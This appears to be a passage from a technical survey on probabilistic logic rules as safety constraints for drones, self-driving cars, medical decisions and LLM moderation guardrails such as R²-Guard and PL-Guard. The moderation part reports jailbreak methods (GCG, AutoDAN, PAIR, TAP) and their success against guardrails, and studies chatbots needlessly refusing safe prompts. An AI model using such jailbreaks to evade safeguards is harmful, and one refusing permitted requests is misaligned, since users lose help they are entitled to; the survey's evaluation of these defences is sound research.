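Hard rules roughly halved two kinds of collision but didn't eliminate any kind. The guard gets most of its information from the network it is checking, so when the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard often does too. The radar provides a partly independent check, because it can detect a solid object that the network doesn't recognise.

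With the guard, the car drives more slowly and runs out of time on more routes. When the network steers into the oncoming lane and the rules permit no way forward, the guard stops the car there. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as categorically different. They are right that a single score can hide the difference, but a car stopped in the oncoming lane isn't safe either, and the guard can't generate an action that would move it out.

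### Flight rules for drones

Of the systems in this section, the drone work led by Simon Kohaut at the Technical University of Darmstadt comes closest to a complete ProbLog-style specification in use. *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Kohaut, Flade and colleagues, 2025) uses *ProMis*, the starting point of this work, to calculate where a drone may fly. It applies hard flight rules to uncertain facts. For example, one program lets a drone fly up to 100 metres from its operator in clear weather and 50 metres in fog, or anywhere over a park, as long as it has enough battery to return.

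Suppose the battery is sufficient, a point is 80 metres from the operator, and the probability of fog is 0.1. The map is inaccurate, so the probability that the point is over a park is 0.3. The flight is forbidden there only if there is fog and no park, so it is permitted with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. Uncertain distances can also be converted into probabilities. If a rule requires at least 15 metres between the drone and a road, and the estimated distance is 18 metres with a standard deviation of 3, the drone complies with probability 0.84.

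ProMis repeats this calculation at every point on a grid to map the probabilities. Kohaut and colleagues tested it on map data from several places and on satellite images, in which a neural network searched for new buildings missing from the map. They did not fly any drones, and the calculation was too slow to keep up with changing conditions.

The probability that a whole flight complies depends on both the probability for each point and how the errors at different points are related. If a route crosses 100 points and each complies with probability 0.99, the whole route complies with probability 0.37 when the errors are independent. When they all come from one shift in the map, the probability could be as high as 0.99. An operator who needs permission for a flight has to know which case applies.

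The hardware evidence comes from *The Constitutional Controller* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2025), in which a palm-sized quadcopter flew around a laboratory course. The drone had to avoid red blocks, keep at least 0.1 metres from yellow ones and slow down over green ones. ProMis assumes that a drone goes exactly where its planner sends it. The Constitutional Controller adds a network that learns from test flights how far the drone strays at different speeds and headings, a quantity called self-doubt. It then averages the probability of compliance over the places where the drone might be. If a planned position has a 99% probability of compliance but the drone has a 30% chance of drifting too close to a yellow block, the average is about 69%.

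Both systems used the same rules, and each flew the drone 45 times, 15 at each of three speeds. With ProMis, the drone crashed on 11 flights, all at the highest speed, where it kept taking the narrow central route. With the Constitutional Controller, it took a different route at that speed and never crashed. The difference between 11 crashes in 15 flights and none is too large to be luck, but 15 flights are too few to show that crashes are rare with the Constitutional Controller, since a true crash rate of 18% would produce no crashes in 15 flights about one time in twenty.

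The rules were identical, so the improvement didn't come from them. The specification was correct and readable, but it failed in most of the fast flights because the model of the drone was wrong, and the learned component corrected that error. The rules did give the learned error model a precise definition of what to avoid.

Although the rules are hard, the planner doesn't treat compliance as a hard requirement. It looks for the path τ with the lowest total cost

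$$\sum_{x\in\tau}\big(-\alpha\ln P(\text{comply at }x)+\text{travel time at }x\big)$$

With α set to 2, as in the experiments, a point where the drone complies with probability 0.5 adds the same penalty as 1.39 units of extra travel time. The drone would therefore accept a probable violation to avoid a long enough detour. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of α determines how much risk the drone takes. The sum also has a term for every grid point, so a grid twice as fine would roughly double the penalty for non-compliance while leaving travel time the same, unless somebody adjusted α. If the drone must never fly over a red block, the planner should remove those points from the search before computing the sum.

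Speed was the remaining obstacle to using such maps in flight. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026), in *Right in Time*, divide the calculation according to how often its inputs change. Roads and parks rarely move, so the system stores their part of the result and recalculates only what depends on ships and other drones. It also ignores input changes of 0.003 or less. In a simulation of New York with recorded ship movements and simulated drones, it updated the probabilities about ten times a second, while ProMis needed about 42 seconds for each update. At the simulated drones' speed of 100 km/h, a drone would travel about 3 metres between updates with the new system and more than a kilometre with ProMis.

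The inference is still exact, but only at the points where the system runs it. The map has 200 by 200 points for about 64 square kilometres, so neighbouring points are about 40 metres apart. A strip narrower than that, whether permitted or forbidden, can run between two rows of points without appearing on the map. For example, the ProMis program with the fog rule also permits flight within 15 metres of a main road, a strip only about 30 metres wide.

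## Applying weighted rules in medicine

Doctors often have to treat a patient even when the record is unreliable, whereas a drone with an unreliable map can stay on the ground. Withholding a drug can also do harm. Rules can help by predicting a disease or a drug interaction, checking a recommendation against a guideline, or limiting what an automated treatment policy may do. Only the last two uses are safety constraints, because a prediction does not rule out any action.

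Most of the studies in this section concern prediction, and all their results on patients are retrospective, obtained by applying models to existing records. None of the studies is a prospective trial, in which researchers would run a system during patients' care and track the patients' outcomes.

### Predicting heart disease

In *Statistical Relational Learning to Predict Primary Myocardial Infarction from Electronic Health Records*, Weiss, Page and colleagues (2012) learned weighted rules from patient records at the Marshfield Clinic in Wisconsin instead of writing them by hand. They matched 1,153 patients who had a first heart attack with an equal number of similar age who hadn't, and removed everything recorded later than one month before the attack. Their method learns a series of small decision trees. Each branch is a rule that combines conditions, such as a diagnosis and a high blood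 pressure reading, and its weight is the number it adds to the log odds of a heart attack.

Overall, the relational model classified 79.1% of patients correctly, barely better than the 78.8% for naive Bayes, a much simpler method. It did better as a screening tool, where missing a patient is the worse error. When the threshold was low enough to catch 99% of the heart attacks, 65.5% of the patients it flagged went on to have one, compared with 59.3% for random forests, the best non-relational method. At that threshold, it wrongly flagged about 52 of every 100 matched controls, while random forests flagged 68. If only one person in a hundred were going to have a heart attack and the error rates stayed the same, about 2% of the people flagged would have one.

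*Early Prediction of Coronary Artery Calcification Levels Using Machine Learning* (Natarajan, Kersting and colleagues, 2013) applied the same methods to data from CARDIA, a study that began following 5,115 American adults aged 18 to 30 in 1985–86. The models predicted which participants would have calcium in their coronary arteries 20 years later. Relational models did this significantly better than non-relational ones, and could link risk factors decades apart, such as smoking in youth and low HDL cholesterol in middle age.

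Using rules like these as constraints would be a mistake. Doctors give heart drugs to people with heart trouble, so taking such a drug may well predict a heart attack and receive a positive weight. A guardrail that blocked prescriptions because of this weight would withhold the drug from the patients who need it most.

### Predicting drug interactions

In *A Probabilistic Approach for Collective Similarity-based Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, Sridhar, Fakhraei and Getoor (2016) used PSL to find pairs of drugs that affect each other. Their model has seven rules of the form

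similar(A, B) ∧ interacts(B, C) ⇒ interacts(A, C)

with one rule for each measure of similarity, such as chemical structure or shared side effects. PSL predicts all the pairs together, so one predicted interaction can support another.

With 807 drugs, the seven rules have about 3.7 billion ground versions. The researchers kept only each drug's 15 nearest neighbours on each measure, which cut the number to roughly 68 million. They also had to adjust the similarities, because most were low and PSL's "and" returns zero when its inputs are too low. For example, if two drugs have a similarity of 0.2 and the known interaction has a truth value of 0.6, the condition has a truth value of zero. The researchers therefore took the cube root of every similarity, which raises 0.2 to 0.58 and the condition's truth value to 0.18.

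The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. INDI is an earlier system based on logistic regression.

| Interactions | INDI | PSL, each pair alone | PSL, all pairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs broken down by the same enzyme | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Drugs with no shared enzyme | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Interactions among 315 drugs in DrugBank | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

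The full PSL model took about 7 hours for each of the ten rounds of testing on 807 drugs, compared with 12 hours for INDI. The results are good evidence that linked soft rules help laboratories decide which pairs to test first, but weaker evidence for using the rules to check prescriptions. The data record an interaction as either known or missing, and a missing entry doesn't mean that a pair is safe. Sridhar and colleagues found support in other sources for interactions in five of the ten highest-ranked pairs that DrugBank didn't list.

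### Logical neural networks for diabetes

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, put the weights inside the rules. Their logical neural network replaces "x and y" with

$$\max\big(0,\min(1,\;\beta-w_1(1-x)-w_2(1-y))\big)$$

where x and y are truth values and training sets β, w₁ and w₂. If all three are 1, this is the "and" of PSL. With x at 1 and y at 0.4, lowering w₂ from 1 to 0.5 raises the result from 0.4 to 0.7. The weight therefore measures how much a rule depends on one of its conditions.

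The researchers wrote five rules for diabetes and trained them on data from 768 Pima women, holding back a fifth for testing. The best rule predicts diabetes if a woman has a family history and is older, or if her glucose, insulin, body mass index and three other measures are all high. It was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the best conventional method, a random forest.

Lu and colleagues may have scored the two methods on different sets of women, which would make that comparison unfair. The rule's score corresponds to 124 correct answers out of 154, the size of the test set. No whole number out of 154 gives the random forest's exact score of 76.95%, but 591 out of all 768 women does. Even if both methods were scored on the same 154 women, a gap of 3.6 points would be a difference of five or six women. The rule also missed 22 of the 55 women in the test set who had diabetes.

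Lu and colleagues argue that doctors can inspect the learned weights and thresholds. But in this rule, the threshold for high glucose is below the median, so more than half the women count as having high glucose. A doctor who read only the rule's wording would misunderstand it.

### EndoGov and the case for hard rules

Guidelines for endometrial cancer, which starts in the lining of the womb, sort patients into four risk groups. The group usually depends on several findings together, but some findings decide it alone. A confirmed mutation in the gene POLE makes a patient low risk even if the tumour looks aggressive under a microscope. Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *EndoGov* that a network trained for average accuracy can miss this, because the abundant evidence from the microscope image outweighs one rare but decisive molecular result.

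EndoGov first collects the evidence. One component compares the tumour image with typical examples of each cell type, another determines the molecular subtype, and a third reads the clinical record. The molecular component uses direct test results if there are any and otherwise estimates the subtype from RNA. The system then checks twelve rules, seven of them hard. If several hard rules apply, the one with the lowest priority number determines the outcome.

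| Priority | Finding | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 | High, or high-intermediate at stage IA with no invasion of the muscle |
| 3 | Mismatch repair deficiency, stage II or later | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or later, or an aggressive cell type | High |

About half the patients match a hard rule. For the rest, the program uses the guideline's risk table. A language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) decides only when the table is inconclusive, and it can't change the result of a hard rule.

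Dai and colleagues tested EndoGov on 541 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. In the table, "violations" is the share of patients whose assigned group contradicted the guideline, out of the 224 who had a deciding finding.

| System | Correct risk group | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied afterwards | 52.9% | 0% |
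| Guideline rules alone | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Hard rules, with logistic regression for the rest | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.9% |

Swapping the language model changed accuracy by 15 points but not the number of violations, so compliance comes from the hard rules. Applying rules to GPT-4o's answers also removed every violation, which shows that the rest of EndoGov isn't needed for compliance. The language model is useful in the grey zone, where the best version beat logistic regression by a clear margin. EndoGov's two violations came from code that wrongly applied the exception to the p53 rule.

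Hard rules also enforce any mistakes in the list. The stage III rule is supposed to cover every molecular subtype, but as printed it has the lowest priority of the hard rules. The rules would therefore classify a patient with a POLE mutation as low risk even if the cancer had spread to distant organs. The program might not follow the printed order, because the published counts of which rule decided each case include no cases decided by the rule for mismatch repair deficiency. One researcher translated the guideline into rules and a second checked them. Three cancer specialists have yet to complete a formal review.

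### When the deciding finding goes undetected

In an audit of 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53, EndoGov detected the finding in 201. The remaining steps happened to put six of the other 11 in the right group, so five patients, 2.4% of the total, were in the wrong group.

The second test was much less reassuring. EndoGov was right for 84.2% of 95 patients from another public collection, CPTAC, compared with 68.4% for logistic regression and at most 31% for neural networks that the researchers hadn't adapted to the new data. All 17 patients who matched a hard rule got the right group. But EndoGov put 14 of the 27 high-risk patients in a lower group because it had mistaken tumours with abnormal p53 for tumours with no deciding finding, so the p53 rule never applied. Compliance measured only after detection would still be perfect, because it leaves out these errors.

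Accuracy here also means agreement with the guideline. The reference labels for the 95 patients come from the same guidelines as the rules, and a similar mapping appears to have produced the labels for the first 541. Survival in the first group offers some independent support, since patients EndoGov classed as high risk died at about seven times the rate of those it classed as low risk. However, the guideline already implies that the two risk groups differ in outlook, and the survival result does not show that using EndoGov would improve treatment.

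Sending doubtful cases to a doctor would have caught the errors in the second test. If EndoGov had decided only the cases that matched a hard rule, all 15 cases it got wrong would have gone to a doctor, along with 63 it got right. It would have decided only 18% of cases by itself. Dai and colleagues have started working with two more hospitals on a prospective study.

### Are the deciding subgroups too rare to learn?

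Dai and colleagues reject training penalties such as semantic loss partly because the subgroups defined by the deciding findings are rare. Their data only partly support this, since POLE mutations occur in 48 of the 541 patients (9%) but abnormal p53 occurs in 158 (29%).

Rarity also matters less for a rule than for a pattern the network must learn from the data. A designer who knows that a POLE mutation means low risk can take any patient's record, change the POLE result to "mutated", and penalise the network unless it predicts "low risk". All 541 records can therefore serve as training examples for the rule.

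The researchers didn't try this, and they acknowledge leaving out rule penalties and training that gives rare subgroups more weight. They did give the molecular subtype directly to the neural networks. The best network's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 46.1%, even though it had more useful information. A drop that large suggests training went wrong, perhaps because the researchers kept the old settings. Two networks with a better way of combining the inputs reached about 71%, with violation rates of 3.3% and 1.4%.

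So the claim that learned constraints fail on these subgroups remains untested. The better argument for hard rules is that once the finding is confirmed, however rare it is, the guideline determines the answer and ordinary code can enforce it.

### Trust in a source as a weight

EndoGov also gives its documents weights, 1 for international guidelines and between 0.20 and 0.33 for expert consensus papers, but these affect only which passages it retrieves. Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, let trust in a source decide the verdict. Their system checks a medical claim against a database of statements and gives each statement t the weight

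$$w_t=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i\,s_i(t)$$

The five signals s_i measure whether the statement has a valid digital signature, how reputable its source is, how recent the statement is, how complete its record of origin is, and how many independent sources agree. Each signal lies between 0 and 1, and each coefficient α_i is 0.2 by default.

The system compares only the most trusted statement on each side, so adding more statements of equal or lower weight doesn't change the result. It verifies a claim if the best supporting weight is above 0.5 and exceeds the best opposing weight by more than 0.3. It rejects the claim if the reverse holds, and otherwise returns "indeterminate". For example, it rejected the claim that NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen) are safe in chronic kidney disease, because the supporting statement, from an unsigned health blog, had a weight of 0.24, while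 the opposing statement, from the European Medicines Agency, had a weight of 0.74.

The weight does not measure harm or the probability that a statement is true. With the default settings, a source with a reputation of zero can verify a claim that nothing contradicts, because a valid signature, a complete record and a recency score of 0.6 give the source a weight of 0.52. A signature proves who issued a statement, but a dishonest publisher can sign one too. A stricter version of the formula, which excludes unsigned statements and averages the other four signals, would give this source a weight of 0.40.

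Farrugia and Dingli ran the system on 50 medical claims, using a database of 98 statements about drugs. The system verified 30 claims, rejected one and left 19 indeterminate. Nobody had labelled the correct verdicts, so these figures don't measure accuracy. The indeterminate claims included all 12 conditional ones, such as the claim that patients with kidney failure shouldn't receive drugs that damage the kidneys. Safety rules usually have this form, so the system abstained on the claims that matter most for prescribing.

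The run also skipped translating claims into logic and used formulas the researchers had written. In a separate test, a language model's translations of the medical claims scored 0.80 on average for logical equivalence, where 1 is perfect. Translations of contraindications scored 0.93, but those of drug interactions scored only 0.48.

The system sensibly abstains when evidence is missing, but it also abstains when the answer is clear. Suppose a claim states that a drug is safe in both pregnancy and kidney disease, and the database contradicts the part about pregnancy but has nothing on kidney disease. The claim is false, yet the system returns "indeterminate", so software that blocked only rejected claims would let it through.

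### A contraindication with conflicting evidence

A prescribing check also needs facts about the patient, and software increasingly estimates them. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing*, a systematic review, describes a broad shift from fixed rules to probabilistic models. One system it covers identifies a patient's medicines with a neural network and looks them up in standard drug databases. If the network misidentifies a medicine, the system looks up the wrong one.

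Suppose an assistant proposes ibuprofen for a man with knee pain. The guideline forbids NSAIDs such as ibuprofen for patients with chronic kidney disease. His history lists no kidney disease, and it shows several earlier courses of ibuprofen with no recorded harm. But a language model has read a recent specialist's letter and gives a probability of 0.4 that he has chronic kidney disease, because a key sentence might refer to his father instead. Assume this probability is well calibrated.

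The guideline becomes the hard rule kidney_disease ⇒ ¬prescribe. A designer might add a soft rule with weight 2 that favours drugs the patient has tolerated before. Three plausible designs all prescribe the ibuprofen with a cut-off of 0.5.

| Design | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Round the fact, then apply the hard rule | 0.4 becomes "no kidney disease" | Prescribe |
| Markov logic with both rules | Probability of prescribing is 0.82 | Prescribe |
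| PSL with both rules | Truth value of prescribing is 0.6 | Prescribe |

The Markov logic result is the most misleading because a preference about what to do has changed the estimate of a fact, as it did with the gambling rules for minors and adults. The preference for ibuprofen lowers the probability of kidney disease from 0.4 to 0.07, because the hard rule allows the drug only if the man's kidneys are healthy. None of the designs breaks the guideline rule as written, yet each would give ibuprofen to a man with a 40% chance of kidney disease, which rules out the drug.

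The remedy from the gambling example also works here. The system estimates the probability of the fact without using the treatment rules, and the cut-off depends on how harmful each possible error is. If giving ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease is ten times as bad as withholding it from a patient without the disease, the system should withhold it whenever the probability of kidney disease is above 1/11, or about 0.09. At a probability of 0.4, it should withhold the ibuprofen, suggest another painkiller and ask for a kidney function test. Once the result is on record, the system can apply the hard rule to a measured fact.

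The history should count for little, since he may have developed kidney disease after his last course of ibuprofen. A trust weight wouldn't settle the question either, because the hospital's signature shows only that the letter is genuine, not that the language model understood the sentence about his father.

### Rules for a course of treatment

None of these studies tests limits on an automated treatment policy, which chooses a series of treatments as the patient's condition changes. The shields for robots and games offer a method, but they don't show that it works on patients.

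Checking each decision separately can fail even for a simple drug. Adults can usually take up to 1 gram of paracetamol at a time and 4 grams in a day. A rule that checks only the size of each dose would permit a fifth gram, so the rule also needs a predicate for the total over the past 24 hours. Hospital software can calculate that total from its records. At home, the patient may also be taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol, so the system has to ask about it before applying the limit.

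## Applying weighted rules to content moderation

No objective test can settle whether a message is abusive, so moderation systems have to rely on classifiers and people's opinions, which often disagree. The first weighted rules for this problem used links between users and messages, while later systems mostly evaluate one message or one exchange at a time.

### Early PSL systems for spam and bullying

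Fakhraei, Foulds and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Spammer Detection in Evolving Multi-Relational Social Networks*, used PSL to interpret abuse reports on Tagged.com, a social network for meeting new people. The reports were unreliable, because spammers reported other users at random and some members reported their opponents in games to get them blocked. The two central rules are

credible(A) ∧ reported(A, B) ⇒ spammer(B)

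spammer(B) ∧ reported(A, B) ⇒ credible(A)

A third rule lowers A's credibility if B is not a spammer. PSL infers the scores for all users together, so reporting an obvious spammer makes a person's other reports more credible.

Counting reports gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.674. Accounting for each reporter's past accuracy raised it to 0.869, and the full set of rules raised it to 0.884. Most of the improvement therefore came from something close to a weighted count of reports, and joint reasoning added little. The reference labels marked accounts that Tagged's security team had cancelled. If the team relied on the same reports, the figures overstate performance somewhat.

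Tomkins, Getoor and colleagues (2018), in *A Socio-linguistic Model for Cyberbullying Detection*, applied PSL to messages involving young people on Twitter. Their rules treat an insult addressed to "you" as evidence of bullying and an insult about "them" as evidence against it. If two users seem to be friends and a message between them mixes insults with teasing, the model is more likely to classify it as teasing. The model also infers the friendships, using who follows and mentions whom.

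The best version had an F1 score of 0.63, 18% better than an earlier method. Unreliable labels limit what this score shows. Three annotators judged 1,798 tweets, and their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. PSL can learn from intermediate labels such as 0.5, so the disputed tweets did not have to be discarded. Keeping them raised the average F1 of the PSL models from 0.56 to 0.59. Even so, on average, fewer than half of the tweets these models flagged were bullying.

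### How R²-Guard combines classifiers

R²-Guard combines the outputs of several classifiers for a single message, either a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply. It has no rules about users or pairs of messages. In the conference version, *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025), the classifiers are OpenAI's moderation service, LlamaGuard, Perspective, Aegis and ToxicChat-T5. The rules refer to 35 categories of harm from the first four classifiers.

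R²-Guard uses 52 rules. Under each of the 35 direct rules, a message in one category is unsafe. The 17 indirect rules relate one classifier's categories to each other. For example, a message with self-harm instructions is also about self-harm. R²-Guard combines the scores and rules by the same marginal inference that raised m1 from 0.48 to 0.66. In Kang and Li's example, a message mentions a drunken sexual encounter and a wish to self-harm. The classifiers give it category scores of 0.32, 0.42 and 0.45 and an unsafe score of 0.48, all below 0.5. The rules raise the probability that it is unsafe to 0.63.

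The indirect rules have a less obvious effect. Suppose m1, with its scores of 0.6 for instructions and 0.48 for unsafe, also has a score for general self-harm. Three rules apply, each with weight 2. Two are direct (instructions imply unsafe, and self-harm implies unsafe), and one is indirect (instructions imply self-harm).

| General self-harm score | P(unsafe), direct rules only | P(unsafe), with the indirect rule |
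|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In this example, the indirect rule works as a consistency check on the classifiers. A general score of 0.3 contradicts the 0.6 for instructions, so the rule makes the MLN discount the 0.6. When the two scores agree, the rule changes almost nothing.

Some of the published indirect rules are doubtful. One is that a message expressing an intent to self-harm does not ask for self-harm instructions, but a person in crisis may well do both. Suppose a message scores 0.9 in both categories and 0.3 for unsafe. With the two direct rules at the average learned weight of 5.57, P(unsafe) is 0.98. Adding this indirect rule at the same weight lowers it to 0.89, although the combination is more alarming than either alone. Another is that self-harm content is not sexual content, which doesn't fit Kang and Li's own example.

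### Simulated labels and clustered circuits

R²-Guard can learn its weights from simulated labels instead of real messages. A program draws random category scores, discards combinations that clearly break an implication between categories, and labels each remaining combination unsafe if any of its scores is above 0.5. This is the same test a simple ensemble applies when it compares the highest score with a cut-off, so the labels contain no information about which messages are harmful.

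The exact weights matter little. Kang and Li gave every rule the same weight and measured the area under the precision-recall curve on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

| Weight of every rule | Area |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.897 |
| 5 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.931 |
| 1,000 | 0.928 |
| Learned from simulated labels | 0.927 |

Rules with a weight of 1,000 are effectively hard, and they work as well as rules with learned weights. On this dataset, then, the benefit came from applying rules to uncertain scores, and softening the rules added nothing. Kang and Li attribute this to including only useful rules.

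The 35 categories and the predicate unsafe have 2³⁶ possible worlds, about 69 billion. To avoid summing over all of them, R²-Guard can use what Kang and Li call a probabilistic circuit, which groups related categories into clusters and processes one cluster at a time. It starts with the classifiers' unsafe score, updates it using the first cluster's rules, and passes the result to the next cluster. If no rule connects two clusters, the final result exactly matches the MLN's, because the clusters share only the predicate unsafe. If the clustering separates categories that a rule connects, the result can differ, which may be why the circuit gives 0.65 for the example message instead of 0.63.

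The circuit reduced the average reasoning time from 0.1123 seconds to 0.0062 with the same accuracy. These timings probably come from an earlier set-up with fewer categories, since the accuracy reported with them is 0.869, not the 0.882 of the main results. Users would hardly notice the saving, because LlamaGuard alone takes 1.34 seconds. The published rules are also easier to compute with than might be expected from the number of worlds. Once "unsafe" is set to true or false, the categories separate into groups of at most four, and the exact answer needs a sum of only 168 terms.

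### What the rules add to the same classifiers

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with eleven other guardrails, but most of them use different classifiers. The most useful comparison is therefore with an ensemble that uses the same classifiers and takes the highest category score. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve and uses the circuit version of R²-Guard.

| System | Five existing datasets | TwinSafety | All six |
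|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, highest score | 0.871 | 0.642 | 0.833 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 0.865 | 0.682 | 0.835 |
| Direct rules only | 0.876 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Direct and indirect rules | 0.902 | 0.780 | 0.882 |

The direct rules add less than 0.01, and the indirect rules add another 0.04, so most of the improvement comes from relating the categories to one another, as R²-Guard's designers intended. Nearly half of the total improvement comes from TwinSafety, a dataset that Kang and Li built from pairs of similar messages, such as a question about where to find cocaine and one about where to find its chemical formula. Without TwinSafety, the gain is 0.03.

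Taking the highest score is also a crude way to combine classifiers. In a separate test, adding LlamaGuard to OpenAI's service lowered the highest-score ensemble's result from 0.870 to 0.854, while R²-Guard's rose from 0.907 to 0.911. Logistic regression on the same scores would be a stronger baseline, though it needs labelled messages. Kang and Li don't report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires logical rules and how much any sensible way of combining the scores would provide.

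### Jailbreaks and false alarms

A jailbreak is a prompt reworded or extended to get past a safety system. Kang and Li tested several kinds of jailbreak on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted how many prompts each guardrail flagged at a cut-off of 0.5.

| Attack | Ensemble | R²-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 100% |
| GCG, which appends optimised strings (five versions) | 65.6% to 81.2% | 97.3% to 100% |
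| AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts | 80.2% | 94.5% |
| PAIR, in which a language model rewords the request | 55.7% | 58.3% |
| TAP, a similar rewording attack | 27.8% | 36.9% |

R²-Guard resists the added strings very well but the rewordings much less well. Some of the drop is legitimate, because rewording can make a request less harmful, for instance by changing a gun to a water gun. For PAIR, two other guardrails score well above R²-Guard in the printed results, at 83.3% and 84.8%. Those numbers exactly match the same systems' averages in another table, so they may be copying errors.

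Every prompt in AdvBench is unsafe, so a guardrail that blocked every message would score 100% in each row. The test therefore can't show whether R²-Guard achieves its detection rate by also flagging safe messages. The other datasets include safe messages, but the area under the curve measures how well a system ranks messages, not how many safe ones score above 0.5.

The formula is somewhat concerning because a direct rule can raise the probability that a message is unsafe but never lower it, so low scores add up. If a message scores 0.05 in each of the 35 categories and 0.30 for unsafe, direct rules with a weight of 5.57 raise that probability to 0.72. Adding the indirect rules reduces it to 0.58, still above the cut-off. Several of the categories are different companies' versions of the same harm, so R²-Guard may be counting weak evidence of one harm four times.

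### How PL-Guard checks an answer

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang et al., 2026) applies ProbLog to a chatbot's whole exchange with a user, so a single rule can cover both the request and the answer. A harmful request is a problem only if the chatbot helps with it, and a refusal only if the request was harmless.

The chatbot, a 14-billion-parameter version of Microsoft's Phi-3, first drafts an answer. The same model then reads the request and the draft and judges one predicate at a time, such as "the response refuses". PL-Guard takes the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" as the next word and rescales them to add up to one. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, the predicate gets 0.75. ProbLog combines these values with rules such as

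`unsafe_cyber_steps :- prompt_cyber_abuse, response_steps.`

If any rule for unsafe help has a probability above 0.5, PL-Guard instructs the model to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise, if any rule for needless refusal is above 0.5, it instructs the model to answer helpfully. If neither applies, it recommends keeping the draft. It uses the highest rule probability instead of the combined probability, so weak violations don't add up as the policy gets longer.

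In one test, the model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It assigned a probability of 0.867 to having refused and 0.621 to the request being harmless in context. ProbLog multiplied these to get 0.539, so PL-Guard correctly recommended answering, but by a narrow margin for such an innocent question. Multiplying also makes the cut-off harder to reach than it looks. If the model assigns 0.7 to the request being harmful and 0.7 to the answer being harmful, the product is 0.49 and the draft passes. If the two judgements aren't independent, the true probability that both are harmful could be as high as 0.7.

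In another prompt, a user asks how to get somebody else's official record. The model scored the request only 0.060 for harm and the answer 0.107, so the rule for unsafe help came out at 0.006 and PL-Guard kept the answer, which directed the user to the relevant government office. The failure came from the model's predicate scores, not from ProbLog's arithmetic. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding predicates for other people's records and for authorisation. They also consider the benchmark's "unsafe" label arguable, since directing someone to an official channel may be the right answer.

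The trace makes such a failure easy to locate, an advantage over a judge that returns only a verdict. But PL-Guard's last step is an instruction to the same chatbot, and nothing checks the chatbot's next response, so PL-Guard encourages compliance without enforcing it.

### How the cost of each error decides the winner

Chatterji and colleagues tested four methods on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many worded to sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. A separate language model, Qwen3.5, graded the final answers. The results below are counts converted from percentages.

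| Method | Unsafe prompts answered harmfully | Safe prompts needlessly refused or limited | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 44 (22.0%) | 5 (2.0%) | 12.3 |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 0 (0%) | 83 (33.2%) | 14.8 |
| Language-model judge | 12 (6.0%) | 13 (5.2%) | 33.4 |
| PL-Guard | 1 (0.5%) | 36 (14.4%) | 30.4 |

PL-Guard allows 11 fewer harmful answers than the judge but makes 23 more needless refusals. If a harmful answer is c times as bad as a needless refusal, PL-Guard's weighted error total is 36 + c and the judge's is 13 + 12c, so PL-Guard is better when c is above 23/11, or about 2.1. When c is above 47, putting the policy in the prompt is better than both.

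Those figures apply only when nearly half the prompts are unsafe. In general, PL-Guard beats the judge if

$$c>\frac{0.144-0.052}{0.060-0.005}\times\frac{\text{safe prompts}}{\text{unsafe prompts}}$$

If one prompt in a hundred is unsafe, c has to be above about 166. A value that high may be reasonable for instructions that could kill somebody but not for a rude joke, so a company might sensibly use PL-Guard for some categories and a judge for others. The calculation probably understates how well PL-Guard would do, because ordinary safe prompts are less confusing than XSTest's.

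The researchers also varied how detailed the policy was.

| Predicates | Harmful answers (of 200) | Needless refusals (of 250) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 41 | 25.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 40 | 25.7 |
| 16 | 1 | 36 | 30.4 |
| 24 | 1 | 36 | 32.5 |

Increasing the number of predicates from 4 to 16 prevents three harmful answers and five refusals, but differences this small could be due to chance. The main comparison uses the same prompts, and these results are the stated reason for using the 16-predicate policy there, so the comparison may slightly overstate PL-Guard's performance.

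ProbLog's contribution is also uncertain. Every rule that determines the action joins two predicates, so a few lines of ordinary code could multiply each pair of scores and pick the largest product. PL-Guard's advantage over the judge may come from asking sixteen narrow questions instead of one broad one. Comparing it with a judge that answered the same sixteen questions would test this, but Chatterji and colleagues didn't include one. They also note that the predicate scores are uncalibrated, so adjusting them or the cut-off could move PL-Guard towards fewer refusals.

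### Steering a model while it writes

R²-Guard and PL-Guard judge text that already exists. A constraint can also act while a language model writes. The model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and a harmless token can commit it to a toxic sentence. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, therefore weight each possible next token by the chance that the finished text will be non-toxic:

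$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)\;\propto\;P_{\text{LM}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(s\mid x_{<t},x_t)$$

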